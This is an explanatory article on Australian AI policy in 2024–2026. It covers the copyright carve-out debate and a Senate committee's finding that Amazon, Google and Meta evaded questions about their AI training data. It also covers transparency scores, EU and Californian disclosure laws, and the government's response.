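The Productivity Commission raised the possibility of a text and data mining exception in an interim report in August 2025. The government ruled one out on 26 October. The Commission's final report in December also found no current justification for overhauling copyright law to help AI development, according to The Music's *ARIA Welcome Productivity Commission's Data Mining Findings*.

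*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI developers, including Anthropic, were still pressing for a copyright carve-out and linking billions of dollars of investment in data centres to it. On 15 July Albanese publicly rejected their demands, saying that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said, in a passage that the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) later quoted back to him.

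Two months later Pocock tabled confidential government proposals in the Senate. Under one option, developers that had deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material whose owners had not digitally protected it. Under the other, collecting societies would license whole fields such as music, including work by non-members. Creators who objected would again have to protect their work digitally. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on", according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

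Cash was right about permission but less so about payment, because both options required developers to make deals, whereas an ordinary exception lets them copy for free. Neither option matched what Albanese had promised in July. The novelist would have to opt out of a scheme she had never joined, with a price negotiated by others, and she could not digitally protect the copy on the pirate site. The government said it was still consulting and wanted creatives to have both control and compensation.

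A new parliamentary committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, reported on 24 November 2026. Its Recommendation 31 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that the committee did not say how payment would work. If the scheme applied only to training in Australia, it would also miss models that developers had already trained elsewhere.

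Four days before that report, Shine Lawyers announced that it was investigating a class action over AI and copyright, reportedly Australia's first. The firm is considering claims against developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Bansal notes that a payment scheme would let developers train on works if they pay, whereas claimants in the class action would argue that the training should not have happened without consent. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

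## Whether the companies avoided the questions

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence objected to how Amazon, Google and Meta used data and accused them of withholding information about it. It wrote that a "refusal to directly answer questions was an ongoing theme" of their replies. It said they had evaded questions about copyrighted works, personal information and users' data, and called their avoidance "disappointing". When the final report came out, Sheldon said that watching the companies dodge questions was like "a cheap magic trick", in a statement quoted in ScreenHub's *‘Unprecedented theft’*. AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* reports that he also accused them of "pillaging our culture, data and creativity".

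Senators outside the government criticised the companies' replies. McGrath and Reynolds, who opposed some of the recommendations, complained of "very unclear responses". Pocock (2024) wrote in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* that the three companies "were not forthcoming".

A company can avoid a question in several ways, and a vague reply can be worse than an open refusal because it can leave senators thinking they have an answer. When Amazon refused to disclose its sources, the senators knew it had not answered. The table sorts ten replies that the committee discussed.

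| Company | Question | Reply | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Does it use Alexa recordings? | A "limited number", to improve the service | Partial answer |
| Amazon | What proportion of them? | Levey promised the figure; the committee never got it | Unkept promise |
| Amazon | Further written questions about Alexa | See the terms of use and privacy policy | Referral to a policy |
| Amazon | Does it train on Kindle, Audible and Prime Video content? | It does not disclose specific sources | Refusal |
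| Google | Does it train on Cloud and Workspace customers' data? | Not by default; only with the customer's permission | Direct answer |
| Google | Does it train on Gmail and Google Books data? | Its models learn from public information on the web | Partial answer |
| Google | Which of 28 products supplied user data? | It uses only publicly available data; see the privacy policy | Partial answer and referral |
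| Meta | Does it train on public posts since 2007? | Yes, adults' posts | Direct answer |
| Meta | Does it train on Messenger and WhatsApp messages? | None | Silence |
| Meta | How could a user in 2007 have consented? | None to the written question | Silence |

Only two of the ten replies in the table are direct answers, but the committee chose which replies to discuss and had an obvious reason to pick unsatisfactory ones. The companies also answered other questions, so the table doesn't show how often they avoided questions overall.

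### Alexa recordings

On 16 August, Ghosh asked Levey whether Amazon captured audio in Australian homes through Alexa, its voice assistant. Levey replied that an Alexa device records nothing until it detects its wake word (Pash, 2024). He said Amazon used "some limited number of voice recordings at a global level to improve the service", and that customers could opt out. He did not know whether the recordings included any from Australia.

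Levey's answer was informative, but "improve the service" could mean that Amazon uses the recordings only to help Alexa recognise speech, or that it also uses them to train general-purpose models. The committee took Levey to have confirmed that Amazon trained AI products on the recordings. That is probably right either way, since speech recognition is itself AI, but many customers would object more to the training of general-purpose models.

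When a senator asked what proportion of recordings Amazon used, Levey said he would provide the figure later, but the committee says he did not. The Parliament of Australia lists a written reply from Amazon to Ghosh on 6 September about data collection through AI products, so Amazon did return to the subject. The Daily Telegraph's *Senators Question Amazon on Worker Treatment and AI Development Transparency* reports that Levey later said he could not give a specific figure for the amount of voice data. It is hard to see why Amazon couldn't give an estimate, since a company that selects recordings for training can count them, and a rough percentage would tell its competitors very little.

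Sheldon then sent Amazon a longer list of questions about Alexa. Amazon referred him to its terms of use and privacy policy, which the committee said left most of the questions unanswered. In 2019, Amazon had answered an American senator, Chris Coons, question by question when he asked about Alexa, and told him that it kept recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them. Those answers dealt with storage and deletion rather than training, but they show that Amazon could explain its handling of Alexa data in some detail.

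Levey deserves more sympathy for his answers about Amazon's contracts with the ABC and news.com.au. Ghosh asked whether Amazon had licensed their news specifically for AI models. Levey said he was not familiar with the contracts, and Sheldon replied, "Oh, come on Mr Levey". But Levey said that, as he understood it, Amazon had licensed the news for Alexa's answers and not for its other services. He declined to speculate further, which was better than guessing.

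### Gmail and the list of 28 products

Doshi gave a clear answer about Google Cloud and Workspace, the services Google sells mainly to organisations. She said Google did not train models on those customers' data unless they had given written permission or opted in. When a senator asked about Gmail and Google Books, she said Google's models learned from "publicly available information from the web". Sheldon followed up in writing with his list of 28 products and services, and Google replied that it trained its AI models only on publicly available data.

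The committee found these replies unclear, but they were less evasive than it suggested. Google had in effect answered "no" to Sheldon about all 28 products, because if it trains only on publicly available data, it does not train on private emails or anything else that users keep private in those products.

Google's answer was too broad to be literally true. Google told users at the time, in the privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot, that it used their conversations, which were not public, to improve its machine-learning technologies. Google researchers had also described in 2019 how they trained Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests the end of a sentence, on users' emails. Google probably meant only the main training of its large general-purpose models, in which case it should have said so.

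"Publicly available" is also ambiguous for services where people publish their own content. Most YouTube videos are public, so Google's answer is consistent with training on them. A reply for each product would have shown whether Google treated Gmail and YouTube differently, which is presumably why Sheldon sent a list.

### Messenger and WhatsApp

Meta did not answer Sheldon's question about private messages. This was the strangest response of all, because the truth would probably have helped the company. Meta had already ruled out training on private messages in Britain. It could also easily have pointed out that WhatsApp encrypts messages between people so that Meta cannot read them.

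A truthful answer might have needed the qualification that Australians could already put questions to Meta's AI assistant inside WhatsApp, and that Meta does receive those messages. But Meta could have explained this in two sentences. Its silence left the senators unable to rule out that it had trained on private conversations, though it is not evidence that it did. McGrath and Reynolds cited this omission in their own complaint about the companies.

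Meta was also less forthcoming in writing than in person about children's photos, although it had almost four weeks to answer Sheldon's written questions.

### Reasons for withholding

Google cited competition and users' privacy as its reasons for secrecy, and Meta cited the scale of its data. Amazon mostly gave no reason in the replies the committee quoted.

Competition is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact mix of sources in a training set and the methods used to filter it, because a rival could learn a lot from them. But a rival would learn almost nothing useful from knowing whether Meta used WhatsApp messages. A company with a real trade secret can also apply to give the evidence in private, so the need for secrecy is a better reason to hold a closed hearing than to refuse to answer.

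Publishing the percentage of Alexa recordings that Amazon uses wouldn't identify anyone, though privacy is a reason not to publish what people said. Even at a large scale, Meta can find out which of its own services supplied data, because its engineers would have had to connect each one to the training system.

Lawsuits are another possible explanation, though none of the replies on personal data that the committee quoted cited them as a reason. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 generally stops people from using what a witness tells a committee against that witness in an Australian court. An American court need not follow an Australian statute, so Meta had some reason to worry that an admission in Canberra about pirated books would help the authors suing it in California. That worry might have justified asking for a private hearing about the books, but it does not apply to the questions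 about Messenger.

### What the Senate could have done

Senate committees normally invite witnesses, but the Senate usually gives its select committees the power to summon people and demand documents. When a witness objects to a question, the Senate's rules require the committee to ask for the grounds and consider them in private. If the committee insists and the witness still refuses, it can report the refusal to the Senate, which can ask its privileges committee to investigate a possible contempt. The Senate can fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt, about what Amazon took in sales every second in 2023. It can imprison a person for up to six months or fine them up to A$5,000.

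The threat of being held in contempt can still embarrass an executive. At an inquiry into supermarket prices in April 2024, Brad Banducci, the chief executive of Woolworths, did not give a direct answer about the company's return on equity, a measure of profitability. Nick McKim, the Greens senator who chaired the inquiry, warned him that he risked contempt and prison.

But Banducci ran an Australian company, and the Senate has much less power over people and records overseas. It cannot in practice enforce a summons in California or Washington state, where many of the relevant engineers work. The Daily Telegraph describes Amazon's two witnesses as based in Toronto and Sydney. The committee could have summoned the one in Sydney, or the companies' Australian subsidiaries, but local policy staff can often truthfully say they do not have the information.

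The committee appears not to have tried to compel answers. The documents listed for the inquiry include no order to answer, and the committee did not recommend that the Senate consider a possible contempt in any of its 13 recommendations. Meta's last reply arrived 33 days before the final report, which was probably too late for a contempt inquiry but left the committee enough time to write back and insist on answers about Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee ceased to exist once it had reported, so it could not follow up after that.

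The companies should answer a simple question without being threatened. But the committee never made them state and defend their grounds for withholding information, so it is partly responsible for how little it learned.

### Transparency scores

The committee supported its complaint by citing Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Google and Amazon had scored poorly in May 2024. It did not give the score for Meta's Llama 2, which was 60 out of 100, slightly above the average of 58. The index was therefore stronger evidence against Google and Amazon than against Meta.

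Sheldon raised Amazon's poor score with Foster at the August hearing. She said that a lot of information was on Amazon's websites and that AI needed an "industry standard" for transparency. When Sheldon suggested Stanford's, she called it an academic standard rather than an industry one. "Oh an independent view rather than an Amazon view," he replied. The score for Amazon's Titan model had, however, risen from 12 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 41 in the second. For the second edition, Stanford asked developers to report on their own models, and many disclosed information they had not published before.

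In the December 2025 edition of Stanford's index, developers' average score fell to about 40, and Meta's fell to 31. Stanford had revised the indicators, so these scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but developers were still especially secretive about training data. The index measures what developers publish, so a company could score poorly and still answer a committee's questions fully.

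### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. They also state whether they trained on data from users of their other products, and describe those products. Sheldon wanted similar information about Google's 28 products.

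A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. They must say, among other things, whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of it.

Both laws let developers describe their training data in general terms, so a novelist couldn't use them to check whether her book was included. But together they cover many of the questions that the companies avoided in Canberra. The EU's Act came into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks before Amazon and Google appeared, and California's governor signed the state's law on 28 September, before Amazon and Meta sent their last replies. The companies already knew that they would have to publish this kind of information elsewhere, so they could hardly argue that it was too sensitive to give a parliament.

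### General-purpose models as "high-risk"

In September 2024 the Australian government published a proposals paper on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, such as requirements to test systems and keep records. It offered three options: adapt existing laws to include the guardrails, pass a framework law and amend other laws to fit, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. In Recommendation 1, the committee chose the AI Act because it thought that adapting laws one at a time would leave gaps and inconsistencies. In Recommendation 2, it asked the government to define high-risk uses by general principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. Recommendation 3 would put all general-purpose AI models on that list.

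The committee gave the companies' behaviour as one reason for Recommendation 3. It wrote that its concerns about these models had "only intensified" after it dealt with the developers directly. It cited the developers' market power, their use of copyrighted and personal data, the many uses of their models, and their avoidance of its questions. Some of the companies had objected that complying would be burdensome, but the committee answered that firms able to build such models could afford to comply.

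Most of these reasons are about the companies, whereas a high-risk category is meant to reflect the harm that an AI system could do. The best reason is the models' range of uses. For example, a hospital that builds a tool on Gemini needs information from Google to judge whether the tool is safe, and may have no other way to get it. Evasive answers support a duty to disclose, which the committee recommended separately for copyrighted works, but they are a poor reason to treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, including a small one from a university that publishes its entire dataset and might not have the money to comply.

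McGrath and Reynolds wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They feared it would reduce productivity when productivity growth was already "near-stagnant". They objected to Recommendations 2 and 3 because they thought a robust set of principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant. Although that is right in theory, companies and regulators will disagree in practice about what a principle covers, and a list settles some of those disagreements in advance. The committee had similarly warned that principles alone could create uncertainty.

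Pocock supported all the recommendations but wanted the guardrails legislation in the next sitting period. The Australian Greens said the focus on high-risk AI neglected mainstream uses, "none of which are without risk", and asked for a national strategy covering both.

### The government's response

In March 2026 the Australian Government neither accepted nor rejected the three recommendations. It said that existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and intellectual property, would remain the foundation of its approach. It did not mention an AI Act, mandatory guardrails or a high-risk category for general-purpose models. In effect, it chose something close to the option the committee had rejected, but without the guardrails.

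The government also committed A$29.8 million over four years to an Australian AI Safety Institute, which will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. The institute is closer to the national AI safety centre that Pocock separately requested than to anything in Recommendations 1 to 3. The government wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator", so it would probably depend on the companies' cooperation to learn what they had trained their models on. Testing a finished model can sometimes reveal a passage the model has memorised, but it can't produce a reliable list of sources.

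One advantage of relying on existing laws is that the privacy regulator can already order a company to hand over information during an investigation, and it has more experience of doing so than a Senate committee. But it can only investigate possible breaches of privacy, and it need not publish what it finds. Australia still has no disclosure law like Europe's or California's that senators could use to find out what data a model was trained on.

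In September 2026, when the Australian Greens (2026) made Shoebridge their AI spokesperson, he complained that responsibility for regulating AI was still "spread across Government" and a jumble of laws.
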